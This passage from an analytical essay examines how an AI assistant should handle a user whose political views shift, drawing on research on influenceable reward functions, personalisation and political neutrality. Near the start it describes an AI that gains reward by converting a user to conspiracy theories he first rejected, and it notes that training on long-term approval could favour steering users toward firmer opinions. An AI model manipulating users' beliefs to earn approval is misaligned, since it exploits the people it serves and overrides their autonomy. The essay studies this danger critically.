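All these targets become harder to defend if the assistant can change the views it is trying to match. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's mental state θ includes her beliefs, emotions and preferences. A reward function *R*_θ scores each of the AI's actions as she would judge it in that state. Because an action can change θ, she may later approve of something she would have rejected before.

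In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He scores the first one at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. The total is −100 after one, 0 after two and +100 after three. An AI that maximises the sum of his scores over three or more steps will therefore convert him, even though he objected at the start.

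Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Version of the person whose judgment counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can reward making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores her earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock her into old views |
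| Natural shifts | The person she would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves the course of her views unchanged | May permit almost no action |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no planning ahead | Can still reward influence that works at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that version |
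| Unambiguous desirability | Every version she could become | May permit only inaction |

Matching the user's latest opinion resembles the first objective, and matching her considered opinion resembles the privileged one. An assistant that kept to her January remark would be using her initial judgment. Periodically retraining the assistant might not help, because if its answers had kept her opposed to immigration, she would express the same view again.

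A user who wavers may be harder to please than one with a firm opinion, because the slant she dislikes in a summary will change over time. Training that rewards long-term approval could therefore favour answers that lead her to a firm opinion on either side.

Under the last objective, the assistant may act only if every version of her would consider the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. Recommending either candidate would probably fail this test, because the January version or the April version would object. Accurately explaining both visa plans is more likely to pass, since both versions could use the explanation.

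Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers in their examples to show what training could reward, so the examples are weak evidence of how often real assistants influence people in this way. In trials so far, ordinary chatbot answers have had small effects, which suggests that the danger is greater for future systems trained over long interactions. The researchers are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count.

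### A profile that records doubt

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also start from how people help one another. They propose aligning an assistant with the standards of a good assistant instead of with its user's preferences. It would still learn those preferences, but as information it needs to do its job. In their account, a good assistant doesn't claim to be certain what someone wants or assume that a preference from one setting applies in another. It lets the user's values change without manipulating them, and it respects other people's interests.

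This user's profile might record that they wanted fewer immigrants in January and September, when discussing rent, but more in April, when discussing care staff. It might add, as an unconfirmed guess, that they want fewer immigrants overall but more care workers. In October, the assistant could ask whether that guess is right before comparing the candidates.

Asking a user about her views takes up her time. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, list the effort of giving feedback among the risks of personalization, and warn that it may fall most heavily on people whom the default serves badly. But the assistant needs to ask only when the answer could change its advice. If two candidates disagree on four issues out of ten, and her profile leaves her views on two of those four unclear, two questions are enough. If both candidates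 wanted to halve work visas, her doubts about immigration wouldn't affect the choice between them.

A harder objection is that asking again may only produce another constructed preference. She might answer one way today and the other way next week. In that case, the assistant could explain which plan would do more for care homes and which, if either, would do more to lower rents, and let her make the trade-off herself.

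The standards also remain unsettled. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people an assistant affects should negotiate them, and they offer only suggestions about the result. The idea of a good assistant doesn't determine how long it should keep a user's political remark, or whether it should tell her that she has contradicted herself. Pointing out the contradiction might help her think, but it might also push her toward a consistency she doesn't need.

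### Balanced information and the rules on neutrality

The remaining option is for the assistant not to target any version of her views. It would explain the two visa plans, the evidence on their effects and the main arguments, and leave the conclusion to her. It wouldn't need to know whether she had a settled view, and it couldn't reinforce a wrong guess about what that view was.

This doesn't rule out all personalization. Kirk and colleagues (2023) distinguish between adapting to a user's values, adapting to her preferred style, and using knowledge about her. An assistant that knew about the care home could explain in plain language how each plan would affect its staffing, without favoring either candidate. Even then, it would be choosing what to emphasize. It also knows about her rent, so leaving out housing would tilt the answer.

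Published standards from OpenAI and Anthropic favour political even-handedness. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts it as bias when a model presents political opinions as its own, covers one side more fully, or amplifies the political slant of a user's question. By that definition, an assistant that adopted its user's slant would be biased. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that compares the quality of a model's answers to matching requests from opposite political sides.

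Governments have set different limits on how AI systems handle politics. A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user", which leaves room for a slant the user has asked for. The order covers government purchases, not consumer chatbots. The European Union's AI Act classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings extra obligations, but a general assistant may not have that purpose. China's 2023 rules on generative AI explicitly require services to uphold "core socialist values".

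Kirk and colleagues (2024) propose three layers of limits on personalization. The law would forbid some outputs, such as incitement to genocide, whatever the user wants. Within the law, each company would set its own limits. One might let users choose a far-left or far-right model, while another might allow only centrist positions. Users would then choose freely within those limits. This scheme determines which opinions an assistant may adopt, but not which of this user's three remarks expresses her opinion.

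Neutrality may also be unattainable. Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that people disagree about what is neutral and that political choices enter at every stage of building a model. Even a short comparison of the visa plans has to put either rents or care homes first, and use some term for the people concerned, such as "migrants" or "foreign workers". If the evidence on rents is lopsided, giving both sides equal space would mislead her, but giving each side space in proportion to its evidence requires someone to judge that evidence.

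Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, for example by presenting several reasonable views, declining some requests or disclosing a model's leanings. Partial neutrality is still worth having, and developers can measure it by checking whether people on both sides consider an answer fair. But even an excellent, balanced answer might leave a user as undecided as before, because information without discussion hardly moved opinion in the deliberative polls.

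That is a reasonable outcome for someone who is torn, but it would frustrate a user who has held the same view on abortion for thirty years and only wants to know which candidate shares it. Her view is stable and she has stated it, so an assistant could match it without guessing. She may still be torn on immigration, and an assistant that treated both subjects alike would serve her badly on one of them.
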